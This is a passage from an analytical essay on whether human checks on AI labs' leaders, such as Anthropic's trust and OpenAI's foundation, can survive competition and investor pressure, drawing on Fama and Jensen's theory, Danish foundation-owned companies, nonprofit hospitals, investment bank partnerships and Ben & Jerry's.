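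These two statements could conflict. If a rival fully automated its research while Anthropic kept people in charge of its own, Anthropic might lose its business, by the reasoning in the prospectus. That would be far worse than the 20-percentage-point gap in growth in the earlier example. Directors chosen by the trust would have to accept that risk to enforce the oversight rule.

They might also find out late that the race had sped up. In the same amendment, Anthropic admitted that it had not noticed large accelerations in its own research as they happened. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's models in mid-July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a further amendment on November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met its policy's threshold for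 AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

Steadiness would also be less of an advantage in a short race. Suppose the market will go to any lab that has at least quadrupled its capital after two years. In the table, the fast lab has about an 8% chance of doing so and the steadier one about 1.4%. The fast lab is more likely to win because of the same variance that made it more likely to fail. Investors who hold shares in many labs, and can afford to lose most of them, would then prefer the fast one.

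Ruin would still matter to labs with little money, since about half of the fast lab's lifetime risk of ruin falls in its first year. The race would probably end before a run of ordinary losses could close a lab with large reserves. For that lab, it would matter more how close its rivals were when its overseers stepped in. If the runner-up is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to twelve months behind, a leading lab that is delayed by two months loses first place one time in six.

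## Why some organizational forms survive: Fama and Jensen's theory

A check that takes up a lab's time or money can still help it compete if it saves more than it uses. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, argued that checks on managers often save more than they use, because people provide money on better terms when the managers who spend it need someone else's approval. This is an economic reason to expect checks at large AI labs, although it applies better to checks that protect investors than to checks that protect the public.

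### The survival criterion

According to Fama and Jensen, the form of organization that survives in an activity "absent fiat", meaning when no authority has imposed a form, is the one that delivers what customers want at the lowest price while covering its costs. They consider only private organizations that depend on voluntary exchange. Alchian had compared firms, but Fama and Jensen compared the rules under which firms operate and counted the problems those rules cause or prevent as part of the cost of production.

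Fama and Jensen treat an organization as a set of written and unwritten contracts. A firm promises fixed payments, such as wages, rent or interest, to most people who deal with it. The residual claimants, usually the shareholders, get whatever is left after those payments, so they bear most of the risk. Placing the risk on one group saves money because employees and suppliers have less need to watch the firm or renegotiate whenever its fortunes change. Residual claimants also gain from lower costs, which let the firm lower its prices.

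Managers may be spending the residual claimants' money instead of their own, which economists call an agency problem. Its cost includes writing contracts and monitoring managers, plus the losses from misconduct that would be too expensive to prevent. An organization whose form keeps this cost down can charge less than its rivals.

### Four steps in a decision

Fama and Jensen divide a decision into four steps. Suppose a lab's head of research proposes a $5 billion training run (initiation). The board approves it (ratification), the research staff carry it out (implementation), and the board later compares the results with the plan and sets the managers' pay accordingly (monitoring). The same people usually handle initiation and implementation, which together make up decision management. Ratification and monitoring make up decision control.

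Separating management from control requires only that nobody has sole power to both manage and control the same decision. One person can still manage some decisions and control others. For example, a division head may approve a subordinate's budget and ask the board to approve the division's own.

In these terms, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the power to ratify releases. Anthropic's trustees exercise control less directly, by choosing most of the directors who ratify and monitor decisions. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg can propose a project, approve it, direct it and judge the result.

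Fama and Jensen's two central hypotheses connect these steps to the residual claims:

- Where the people who manage decisions do not bear most of the resulting gains and losses, the organization separates decision management from decision control.
- Where a few people both manage and control decisions, those same people hold most of the residual claims.

A small restaurant fits the second pattern. Its owner knows the suppliers, the cooks and the regular customers, and could not easily pass that knowledge on to a board, so a board would add expense and little insight. The owner also bears the loss if the restaurant's money is wasted, so nobody else needs a board to protect them.

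But this arrangement has drawbacks. The restaurant needs an owner who has money and is willing to take risks, as well as skill at running restaurants. Because the owner's wealth is tied up in one business, they may also turn down risky investments that would have lowered its costs. These problems grow with the amount of capital a business needs. Outsiders who supply capital need protection, and Fama and Jensen predicted that even a small firm would separate management from control when it took venture capital from them.

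### How the theory explains four kinds of organization

An open corporation is a company whose shares anyone may hold without having any other role in it. It can raise large sums because its shareholders can spread their wealth over many companies and need no skill in running any of them. Shareholders have three protections against managers. The share price reflects what investors think of management's decisions. An outsider can buy enough shares, or win enough votes, to replace the board. The board approves major decisions and can dismiss the chief executive.

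Fama and Jensen think shareholders can safely leave the board to experts because a takeover is available as a last resort. These experts include some of the company's own managers, who know the most about it. The outside directors are mostly senior people from other complex organizations. They care more about their reputations than their fees, and their reputations suffer if their oversight fails so badly that a raider has to take over the company.

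Law and accounting partnerships restrict residual claims to the professionals who do the work. A lawyer who knows a client's case both manages and controls it, so the firm relies on the lawyer's own stake and on colleagues, who keep watch because they share the liability. In a large partnership, each partner's income depends on many people the partner never sees. These firms therefore separate management from control by having a committee approve new offices and admit and dismiss partners. All the committee's members are partners, because partners can judge the work without outside experts.

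In a financial mutual, such as a mutual savings bank or a mutual fund, the customers are the residual claimants. They can withdraw their money on demand, and each withdrawal removes assets from the managers' control without a vote. The board therefore matters less and mainly guards against fraud. Fama and Jensen cite two savings associations whose annual meetings drew four depositors in total over more than a decade.

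A nonprofit funded by donations has no residual claimants. If it had shareholders, donors would worry that their gifts would end up as dividends. Managers could still waste the gifts, and no raider can buy a nonprofit to stop them. Its board therefore includes few or no managers as voting members. The members are generally donors who serve without pay and often choose their own successors. Even a small, simple organization such as a theater company has such a board. Its artistic director makes nearly all the decisions and knows the most about them, but is spending other people's money.

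Fama and Jensen knew of one exception, the Roman Catholic Church, which depends on donations but has no board of donors with real control. They suggested that other commitments take the place of such a board. Celibate priests have no families to enrich, and their training is of little use to another employer, so their interests stay close to the Church's. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a defender can always look for a substitute when a board is missing.

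Fama and Jensen's evidence is descriptive. They show that very different organizations have similar controls, but they do not compare the failure rates of organizations with and without those controls.

### Applying the theory to AI labs

Knowledge at an AI lab is spread among many people. The testers know what a model might help an attacker do, the engineers know what the next training run will cost, and the sales staff know which customers are about to leave. Fama and Jensen would expect such a firm to have the people with the knowledge make proposals and others approve them. But they would expect the same division below the top level of a complex firm even if its leaders owned most of the shares. The spread of knowledge is therefore as much a reason for internal review at Meta as at Anthropic, but it does not explain why anyone should be able to overrule the chief executive.

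Fama and Jensen's case for a check on top managers depends on who bears the gains and losses. If Meta spends $10 billion on a project that yields nothing, Zuckerberg, who owns less than 15% of the shares, bears less than $1.5 billion of the loss, and the other shareholders bear the rest. In Fama and Jensen's theory, someone other than Zuckerberg should therefore ratify and monitor the project. They wrote that where one manager dominates a corporation because nobody else ratifies and monitors decisions, the organization "suffers in the competition for survival".

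Labs can hardly avoid the problem by having their founders own everything. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic's October filing revealed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Landlords and suppliers will accept promises on that scale only if a large amount of shareholders' money backs them, more than Anthropic's seven founders could provide. Fama and Jensen give this need for backing as one reason why open corporations exist.

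Yet Meta has thrived under founder control, and many newly listed companies have a similar share structure. Fama and Jensen thought that most executives who seem to dominate a company are in fact good at working with its controls, and pointed out that boards regularly remove such people. That argument does not apply to a founder who can outvote everyone who might remove them and can block any takeover.

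Their theory could still accommodate Meta in other ways. Zuckerberg's minority stake is worth a vast fortune, so he has strong reasons to avoid waste. Investors may also think a gifted founder is worth the risk. Founder control over other people's money fits the theory poorly, but one successful company does not refute it.

Anthropic's founders may come to have a smaller financial stake in their decisions. Lichtenberg reports that each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and that they can do so without losing their 50.1% of the general vote. A founder who owned 2% of the company would keep 0.4% and the same say in how the founders' votes are cast. By Fama and Jensen's reasoning, outside shareholders would then need more protection, because the founders would lose less from a bad decision. But like the priests' vows, the pledge also weakens the motive to get rich at others' expense.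 It does little to restrain a founder who cares more about winning the race to build advanced AI than about money.

Good overseers need both knowledge and a reason to use it. The trust put Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, on Anthropic's board. He closely matches the outside director in Fama and Jensen's account because he runs another complex organization and, according to Anthropic, has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines.

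The trustees look more like a nonprofit's board, since they choose their own successors and include no managers. But they are not donors, and Anthropic pays them without giving them equity, so neither a costly delay nor a reckless release would make them poorer. Their motive to act has to come from conviction or reputation. In an open corporation, the threat of a takeover puts directors' reputations at risk, but the founders' votes rule out a hostile takeover of Anthropic. An accident that the trustees could have prevented might still do their reputations lasting damage.

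Fama and Jensen's restriction to voluntary exchange also matters for OpenAI, whose foundation kept control of the company on terms negotiated with two attorneys general. Because public officials helped preserve the form, its survival so far is poor evidence that the market favors it.

### Whom the checks protect

In the organizations that Fama and Jensen describe, the people a check protects also supply the money. Shareholders will pay more for shares in a company whose managers cannot easily waste its funds, and donors will give more to a charity with a vigilant board. The organization can therefore raise capital more cheaply, and the savings cover the cost of the check.

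Mission guardians have a wider task. Anthropic designed its trust to balance the interests of the public with those of its stockholders. Most people neither invest in the lab nor buy from it, so they do not pay for the protection they get. For example, someone harmed by an attack on a power grid has no contract with the lab whose model the attacker used.

Suppose delaying a model's release by two months would cost a lab $1 billion in profit and prevent an expected $5 billion of harm. The lab would bear $0.3 billion of that harm through lawsuits and lost customers, and other people would bear the remaining $4.7 billion. A board that served only shareholders would release the model on schedule, because the delay would leave shareholders $0.7 billion worse off. A mission guardian might order the delay. If the lab bore $2 billion of the harm instead of $0.3 billion, both would choose to delay.

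The theory can therefore explain why checks survive when they stop decisions that would harm the lab itself. When a check protects only outsiders, the lab has to recover the $0.7 billion from people who value the protection, or find investors willing to forgo that money.

### Purpose as a substitute for shareholders

Businesses can discipline their managers without shareholder control. In *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025), the law professors Hwang and Lund asked why businesses controlled by nonprofits or charitable trusts can prosper even though shareholders have little or no power over them. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that nonprofit status reassures customers who cannot judge quality. Hwang and Lund thought this could not explain why nonprofits control companies that make beer, furniture or car parts.

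They proposed that a sincere purpose can replace much of the monitoring that shareholders do. It helps managers make hard choices. For example, the clothing company Patagonia expanded its repair and resale business knowing that this would reduce sales of new clothes. A sincere purpose also motivates employees, who may work harder and accept lower pay for a cause they believe in, and it gives them a reason to object when leaders stray from the mission. Such a business can reinvest profits that shareholders would otherwise have pressed it to pay out.

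Hwang and Lund cite a 2019 study by Claudine Gartenberg, Andrea Prat and George Serafeim, which covered nearly 500,000 people at 429 firms. Firms with a clear sense of purpose had better accounting results and stock returns. This supports the view that purpose helps firms, but it is weaker evidence that purpose can replace shareholders, since firms with stock returns have shareholders. Success may also make it easier for employees to believe in their employer.

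AI labs are a hard case for the theory because many of their employees are shareholders. Hwang and Lund argue that employees believe in a purpose when they see the firm give up profit for it, and that paying people in stock can weaken their motivation to serve it. Employees with valuable shares already have a financial reason to work hard and object to waste, so an observer cannot easily tell whether their good behavior comes from the purpose or the shares.

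The same problem affects Hwang and Lund's main example, the revolt at OpenAI in November 2023. About 730 of 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Sam Altman. Hwang and Lund interpret this as employees enforcing the mission against a misguided board, and the employees' letter accused the board of undermining the mission. But OpenAI's structure allowed it to award equity to its staff, and the crisis threatened the value of that equity. Microsoft also offered to hire anyone who left, which made the threat easier to carry out. Employees therefore had reason to sign the letter whether they cared only about money or believed in both the mission and Altman.

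The mission did not settle the dispute. One director told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission, while the employees thought they were defending the mission. Whichever side was right, the employees used their power against the directors, who had the formal authority to overrule the chief executive. So employees can take over the role of shareholders and still weaken the check on a lab's leaders.

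Hwang and Lund contrast OpenAI with Amazon, where more than 450 employees asked the company in 2018 to stop selling facial recognition software to the police. Amazon refused. Hwang and Lund conclude that employees have less power to enforce a purpose in a company run for profit. But the cases differ in at least two other ways, and two cases are too few to show which difference mattered. OpenAI's employees wanted the same outcome as its investors, whereas Amazon's wanted the company to give up sales. The signatories were also nearly all of OpenAI's staff but only a tiny fraction of Amazon's.

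A better test would be a dispute in which employees supported a decision that made their own shares less valuable. Suppose a delay would lower the share price by 5%. A researcher with $4 million in shares would lose $200,000, and a colleague with $20 million would lose $1 million. They might support the delay anyway, but only if the purpose were worth that much to them.

Such a dispute could decide what happens to Anthropic's trust. Hwang and Lund doubted that the company's structure would protect its purpose, partly because shareholders at the time could rewrite the trust's rules. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders and employees together now hold that power. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company planned to give employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. If the trustees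 forced a costly decision on the founders, employees whose shares had just lost value might have the deciding votes.

Hwang and Lund expect firms that combine a protected purpose with outside investors to do best where they need a lot of capital, earn high margins and face strong competition for customers and staff. Competition then disciplines managers whom shareholders cannot remove. Labs clearly need the capital and face the competition. But competition mainly hurts labs that are wasteful or slow. It will hurt a lab that releases a dangerous model too early only if enough customers or employees care about the danger and find out in time.

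### Private fitness and social value

Even if Fama and Jensen are right about which forms survive, those forms may not be the best for society. Their criterion concerns the price customers pay and the costs the firm has to cover. A factory that dumps its waste in a river can charge less than one that treats its waste, and may outlast it for that reason.

The delayed release has the same structure. Even if the $1 billion of lost profit counts in full as a cost to society, the delay leaves society $4 billion better off. But it leaves the lab $0.7 billion worse off, so over many such decisions competition would favor a lab that never delayed. If trusts and foundations disappeared from the industry, that would not show they had been useless. They could also survive without having protected anyone, because an unused check costs almost nothing.

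Lawsuits, lost customers and new regulations can make a firm bear some of the harm it causes the public. This narrows the gap between private and social value for harms that a court can trace to a particular lab. It works least well for the largest harms, because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. If a lab worth $1 trillion caused $5 trillion of damage, its owners would bear at most a fifth of it, so even a board that served them perfectly would take too little care.

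The law can change which checks are profitable. Fama and Jensen include legal constraints among the factors that determine an organization's costs. If a law made the lab pay for the full $5 billion of harm in the example, the delay would leave the lab $4 billion better off, and a board that cared only about shareholders would order the delay. The same check would then help the lab compete, even though only the law had changed.

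## How constrained companies have fared in other industries

Since Fama and Jensen wrote, researchers have found that Danish companies controlled by foundations and American hospitals not controlled by private investors closed less often than their investor-controlled counterparts. But part of the Danish companies' advantage may come from founders giving foundations companies that were already more likely to survive, and part of the hospitals' advantage may come from laws and subsidies that protect nonprofits.

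### Foundation-owned companies in Denmark

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that controls a business. The founder typically gives it shares in an established company and cannot take them back. The foundation has no owners, and its directors usually choose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do. Fama and Jensen's theory suggests that companies controlled this way should be badly run, because nobody who gains from their profits can replace the people in charge.

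Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, followed 394 foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 other Danish companies a year. The foundation-owned companies had 817 employees on average, compared with 38 for companies in general. They used regressions to adjust for size, profitability, industry and year, rather than pairing each foundation-owned company with a similar one. They then repeated the comparison with large companies only, and with companies in which a family held at least 5%.

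| Foundation-owned companies compared with | Odds of closing in a given year | Equity as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|
| All other companies | 36% lower | 11 percentage points higher |
| Other large companies | 58% lower | 8 points higher |
| Family-owned companies | 29% lower, but possibly by chance | 6 points higher |

These figures, calculated from the regression coefficients, are for companies that had not made a loss the year before. The extra equity fits Dutta and Radner's argument that firms with reserves outlast firms that pay out their earnings. The foundations also seem to have acted on bad results. Fewer managers normally left the foundations' companies than left others, but a loss raised the number of departures by more than it did at other companies. The increase was not clearly larger than at other large companies.

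The closures include mergers as well as bankruptcies, so a foundation that refuses to sell its company improves the survival figures without making the company any stronger.

Thomsen and colleagues also estimated that 30% of foundation-owned companies survive beyond 40 years, compared with 10% of others. This gap is harder to interpret because a founder often sets up the foundation some 30 years after starting the company. A company that fails in its tenth year, before its founder would have set up a foundation, is counted as a failure in the other group. The comparison therefore suffers from survivorship bias, since many companies had to survive for decades before they could join the foundation-owned group.

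Suppose 1,000 companies start in the same year, and each has a 3% chance of closing every year, whoever owns it. After 30 years about 401 remain, and the founders of 50 of them set up foundations to own them. After 60 years, about 20 of those 50 companies (40%) are still running, compared with about 141 of the other 950 (15%). The foundation-owned companies look nearly three times as likely to last, even though ownership made no difference, because they had all survived 30 years before the foundations took over.

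Starting the count at age 30 would remove this bias, because 40% of each group would then survive the next 30 years. Thomsen and colleagues made that comparison and still found a wide gap. Among companies that reached age 30, 80% of the ordinary ones had disappeared by age 60 (roughly 5% a year), compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones (roughly 1% a year).

Foundation ownership may not be the cause of even this gap. The survival curves do not adjust for company size, and founders may prefer a foundation when their company already looks likely to last. Thomsen and colleagues think such selection is very likely, and they cannot separate it from the effect of ownership with their data.

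Research has found that foundation-owned companies are about as profitable as listed companies with ordinary investors, but take less risk and grow more slowly. Control by people with no claim on the profits therefore does not seem to ruin a company. Slower growth would matter more in the AI industry, where a lab could stay profitable for years while its share of the market shrank.

Foundations may also change how companies behave. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a 28-country comparison in which foundation-owned firms scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher than conventional firms on environmental, social and governance ratings. But these ratings depend partly on what companies disclose, so they are weak evidence that a foundation ever blocked a profitable decision.

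The Danish sample is also a poor match for AI labs because its foundations have different goals. Thomsen and colleagues left out foundations whose business interests came second to charity, and an industrial foundation's most important goal is to preserve its company, so it has little reason to endanger the business. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, have to put safety ahead of profit when the two conflict. Thomsen and colleagues add that foundation ownership suits companies that can pay for much of their growth out of earnings. Anthropic cannot do this because it has $895.4 billion of spending commitments.

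### Nonprofit hospitals

Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals work side by side in the United States, and many nonprofits put a public purpose first. *Control Without Ownership* (Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios, 2025) compared the two using data from 2000 to 2018. About 0.9% of for-profit hospitals closed each year, compared with about 0.2% of nonprofits after adjusting for differences between hospitals and for conditions in each state. Hospital systems also took over 4.8% of for-profits a year, but only about 2.8% of similar nonprofits.

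Lewellen and colleagues found that nonprofit hospitals closed less often than for-profit ones mostly because nonprofits with poor financial results were more likely to stay open than for-profits with poor results. If the gap existed only because good management kept nonprofits out of financial trouble, those that did get into trouble should have closed about as often as for-profits in the same position.

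One reason is that nonprofits can draw on tax breaks, donations, government grants or endowments. According to Brookings, tax-exempt hospitals hold far more cash than comparable for-profits and perform worse financially. The cash may be a sensible reserve of the kind Dutta and Radner described. It may also let managers avoid changes that an owner would demand.

Lewellen and colleagues found several signs of weak discipline. The average nonprofit hospital system had 19.8 directors, compared with 9 at for-profit systems of similar size, and its independent directors were typically unpaid, with no financial stake. Chief executives' pay rose and fell with profit, but not with the quality of care or the amount of charity care.

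Takeovers threatened managers' jobs. Annual chief executive turnover at a nonprofit rose by about 10 percentage points after a takeover, compared with an average of 12%. But nonprofits that gave poor care or little charity were no more likely than others to face a takeover, so their managers could fail at the mission without much risk to their jobs. A trust at an AI lab might likewise last for decades because nobody could punish its trustees for neglecting their work.

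State law also shields nonprofit hospitals from takeovers. In states where no official had to approve the purchase of a nonprofit, nonprofits were 1.1 percentage points less likely than for-profits to be acquisition targets in a given year. Where the law required one approval, the gap was 3.7 points. Such rules accounted for more than half of the overall difference. They also seem to have discouraged buyers who might have rescued failing hospitals, since nonprofits with poor finances closed more often in the stricter states.

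A low closure rate can be a sign of waste. Hansmann, Kessler and McClellan (2003) observed that demand for acute hospital care had fallen faster than hospital capacity over the previous 20 years. In a shrinking industry, hospitals that stay open may be keeping beds that patients no longer need.

The nonprofit form still affects how organizations behave. According to *Corporate behavior when running the firm for stakeholders* (2025), hospitals that became for-profit cut spending on emergency rooms and on patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. They also replaced doctors on their boards with business graduates. Nearby nonprofits then had more emergency visits and higher costs. Nonprofit status had therefore been making the hospitals provide expensive care that they cut back after converting, and some of the expense passed to the nearby nonprofits.

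AI labs would have to bear the same kind of expense, but the donations and tax breaks that help hospitals are unlikely to cover the losses of a lab that spends tens of billions of dollars on computing.

### The end of the investment bank partnership

Competition can remove a form of organization even when the companies that used it survive. Until 1970, the New York Stock Exchange did not let member firms sell shares to the public, and investment banks were partnerships or closely held private companies. Partners had their own money invested in the firm and could not easily sell their stakes, which gave them a reason to stop colleagues from making quick profits at a client's expense. This was not checked governance, because the partners supervised one another.

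Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette, then ten years old, was the first firm to break with the arrangement. Puck recounts that its co-founder Dan Lufkin brought the firm's new application to sell shares to his first meeting as a governor of the exchange, on May 22, 1969. Benzinga's *This Day In Market History* (2021) dates the offering to April 9, 1970. Other banks followed in waves over the next three decades.

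Goldman Sachs was the last of the largest banks to go public. According to Goldman Sachs, its management committee considered incorporating in 1971 and had new business cards printed before deciding against it. A 1986 proposal to go public led to emotional arguments but no vote. The partners voted to go public in 1998, and the bank sold its first shares on May 4, 1999, raising $3.657 billion. Its prospectus listed three reasons for going public, the first of which was to secure permanent capital for growth.

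Morrison and Wilhelm (2008), in *The Demise of Investment Banking Partnerships*, attributed the partnerships' decline to new technology. Bankers used to learn to handle clients and complex deals by working beside senior colleagues. No contract could guarantee good teaching, but partners had a reason to teach because the value of their stakes depended on the next generation. As computers and financial engineering spread after 1970, banks relied less on this personal knowledge and needed more money for equipment and trading.

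A partnership could not raise that money simply by adding partners, because each partner would then have less reason to train junior bankers. Suppose the time a partner spends training a junior banker is worth $1 million to the firm. With 100 equal partners, that partner gains $10,000. With 1,000, the gain is $1,000. *Investment Bank Governance and Client Relationships* (Chen, Morrison and colleagues, 2018) summarizes the theory as a trade-off in which banks went public when the gains from large investments outweighed the advantages of partnership.

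Those advantages seem to have been real. Chen and colleagues studied securities issued between 1960 and 1998 by companies that had previously dealt with one of 30 banks. Clients were more likely to leave as their bank became more complex, measured by its capital, its number of senior bankers and whether it had gone public. The researchers interpret this as a loss of trust. Morrison and Wilhelm co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent test of their theory, but it suggests that competition removed an organizational form that clients valued.

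Some clients continued to pay for independence. Morrison and Wilhelm, in *Two Modes of Investment Banking*, describe small advisory firms that emerged around 1990 and offered advice without the conflicts of interest at banks that also trade. These firms found a niche, a group of customers whose preferences support a kind of firm that would otherwise lose. But advisers need little capital, unlike AI labs, so their success doesn't show whether AI labs would have a similar niche.

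The banks' history is a warning for labs because new technology made capital more important than the benefits of partnership. Twenty-nine years passed between the first flotation and the last, so even strong pressure can work slowly. But a bank had to give up its partnership to raise money from the public, because the partners were its source of capital. A trust does not have to supply a lab's money, so a lab can sell shares to the public and keep its trust, as Anthropic did in 2026.

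### Ben & Jerry's and the guardians' veto

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's comes closer to an AI lab with outside checks, because it had a profit-seeking owner and directors whom that owner did not choose. Fried and Reiter reconstructed its history largely from contracts, court filings and press reports. Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in their paper, so their judgment of the directors warrants some caution.

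Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and kept control through dual-class shares after it went public in 1984. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak. The consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed to divide power over the company to secure the deal.

Unilever would appoint the chief executive and control finances and operations. An independent board would protect the company's social mission and its brand, and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Nine of the board's eleven seats went to directors who chose their own successors, and only a majority of those directors could remove one of them. Unilever, which owned all the shares, filled the other two seats.

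For two decades, Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever kept their conflicts private. The board supported flavors tied to progressive causes, and its members sometimes considered suing Unilever. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. According to the board's own lawsuit, its members objected that the closure would violate the social mission, and Unilever gave way. If this one-sided account is accurate, the directors overruled their owner on an expensive decision and kept their seats, which is good evidence that the constraint worked.

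The public dispute concerned Israel. Avi Zinger had made and sold the ice cream there under license since the late 1980s, including in territory beyond Israel's 1967 borders. On July 19, 2021, after a decision by its board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the license when it expired at the end of 2022, because it considered sales in that territory inconsistent with its values. Israeli law does not let a company refuse customers in the territory while serving those in Israel, so ending those sales would have meant leaving Israel altogether. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise to stay in Israel under another arrangement, but the board publicly disowned that promise.

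Most of the backlash fell on Unilever. At least half a dozen US states told their pension funds to sell its securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its shares. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value within a short period. But it also reported disappointing financial results around the same time, so the dispute probably does not explain the whole fall.

In June 2022, Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by transferring to him the rights to run the business in Israel and the territories. Zinger could now sell the ice cream there indefinitely, an outcome the directors had helped bring about even though they had wanted to end those sales.

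The directors sued too, and in December 2022 they won some concessions. Unilever promised to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers and to provide $5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups. The directors sued again in 2024, claiming that Unilever had blocked donations and suppressed the company's statements.

In December 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new parent added a retroactive nine-year term limit to Ben & Jerry's bylaws, which disqualified Mittal and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Magnum planned to appoint a new independent chair, who would choose new directors. In early 2026, the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

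The company survived and its independent board still existed legally, but everyone who had used the board's power against the owner was gone. Fried and Reiter classify these directors as guardians whom investors could not remove. The new bylaws cast doubt on that classification, unless a court overturns them.

Critics usually predict that mission guardians will do too little, because investors, founders and employees with shares will wear them down. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also do too much. They do not count a loss to investors as a failure in itself, since guardians exist to give up some profit for the mission. In their view, the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's failed because the directors both hurt investors and defeated their own purpose.

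The dispute also shows how broadly guardians can interpret a mission. Fried and Reiter note that the company's historical priorities included sustainability, charity and opposition to growth hormones in milk, and that its articles described the mission as nonpartisan. The directors still thought the mission covered the license in Israel. A lab's promise to benefit humanity is even vaguer, so the lab's guardians could use it to defend a wider range of costly decisions, including mistaken ones.

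### Fried and Reiter's comparison and prediction

Fried and Reiter reject the idea that companies such as Bosch and Novo Nordisk show that guardians can succeed where those at Ben & Jerry's failed. Organizations with a mission control Bosch and Patagonia, but neither company has outside investors who would lose money when the mission came first. Novo Nordisk and Hershey have outside investors, but the organizations that control them want much the same thing as those investors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation funds research, universities and hospitals, and the trust that controls Hershey supports a school, so both can give more when their companies earn more.

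AI labs need outside investors, and their missions could require them to give up a great deal of profit. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined outside investment with such a mission under guardians who can override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Fried and Reiter's distinction is useful, but OpenAI does not fall entirely on one side of it. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company, so it too has more to spend on good causes when profits rise. That could make its directors less willing to block a lucrative release. The directors may therefore be more likely to do too little than the comparison with Ben & Jerry's suggests.

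Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will deliberately choose guardians whom investors cannot remove, given what happened at Ben & Jerry's and in OpenAI's 2023 crisis. In a shorter version of their argument, they expect companies that do install guardians to add a kill switch like Anthropic's.

Two crises at two companies are weak evidence of how often such guardians cause trouble. Ben & Jerry's had its public crisis after 21 years, and OpenAI had its crisis about four years after Microsoft first invested. Two crises in 25 company-years is a rate of 8% a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 29%. Within 20 years, about 18% of such companies would have a crisis at the low end of that range, and almost all would at the high end.

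The two companies also gave their guardians different powers, a difference that pooling the cases ignores. OpenAI's directors had full control of the business and could dismiss its chief executive. Ben & Jerry's directors could not dismiss theirs, which may be why they fought through public statements and lawsuits.

Fried and Reiter may also have found failures more easily than successes, because reporters cover guardians who start an international boycott but not those who quietly persuade a small private company to change its plans. If such companies exist, a sample of three will exaggerate the danger.

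Many Danish founders gave their companies to foundations, which are owners that investors cannot remove. The Danish record is only weak evidence against the prediction, though. Thomsen and colleagues selected companies that foundations already owned in 2003, so their sample has survivorship bias and leaves out any company that a foundation had ruined before then. Most of the founders had also handed over mature companies, so they were not asking new investors to pay for a young company's growth while someone else decided how much profit to give up.

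The prediction could come true for reasons other than guardians. As Alchian's argument implies, an arrangement can be rare because few people try it, and few founders want anyone to be able to overrule them.

Anthropic's listing is an early test of the predictions Fried and Reiter made in May 2026, five months before the company's prospectus. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees must now act together to overrule the trust, outside investors bought shares without any power to remove it. Fried and Reiter could therefore be right that companies will avoid guardians whom nobody can remove, but wrong that outside investors will insist on having the power to remove them.

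## Whether investors starve checked labs of capital

Investors who cannot remove a lab's overseers can still refuse to fund the lab, or pay less for its shares. OpenAI's investors used this power in 2024 and 2025 to press for a new corporate structure. But Anthropic kept its trust and still raised a record sum when it went public in November 2026, so its checks did not keep investors away while money was plentiful.

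### How repeated fundraising puts pressure on a check

An AI lab orders chips and data centers long before it can sell the models that will run on them. When its revenue does not cover those orders, it raises money from investors, spends it and then raises more. Many investors prefer to pay in stages, which economists call staged financing, because they can see what a company did with the last round before they risk money on the next.

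Suppose a lab's trustees delay a release, sales fall short, and the lab has enough cash for another year. It needs to raise $20 billion, and investors know when its money will run out. They offer full price for its shares if the trustees give up their power over releases, or 10% less if the trustees keep it. The founders and employees own shares, so the lower price would cost them money. If they accept it to preserve the trustees' power, they may face the same choice at the next funding round.

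Investors who want a check removed need to succeed in only one funding round if the lab never restores it. If the lab has a 10% chance of giving up the check in each round, the check has a 59% chance of lasting five rounds and a 35% chance of lasting ten.

A lab that keeps its check and accepts a lower price from investors may grow more slowly than its rivals, which Price's equation counts as selection. If the lab gives up the check instead, it can grow as fast as they do, and the equation counts the loss of the check as a change within the lab. Investors could therefore remove checked governance from the industry without depriving any lab of capital.

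After OpenAI's 2023 crisis, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School argued that because AI companies need so much cash, "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive." Fried and Reiter quote him and also cite the legal scholar Gad Weiss. Weiss argues that venture capitalists can use staged financing to make a startup give safety a lower priority, and that large technology companies with influence over the startup can do the same for their own ends.

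Tallarita's argument implies that any lab that needs enough money is vulnerable to pressure from investors. In Weiss's version, the pressure depends on who supplies the money and how often the lab has to raise it, so a lab has more ways to limit it. A lab could raise several years' money at once, or sell shares to thousands of small buyers who cannot negotiate terms. Both arguments assume that the lab needs investors more than they need it, but the lab can set the terms when investors are competing to fund it.

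### The conditions on OpenAI's money

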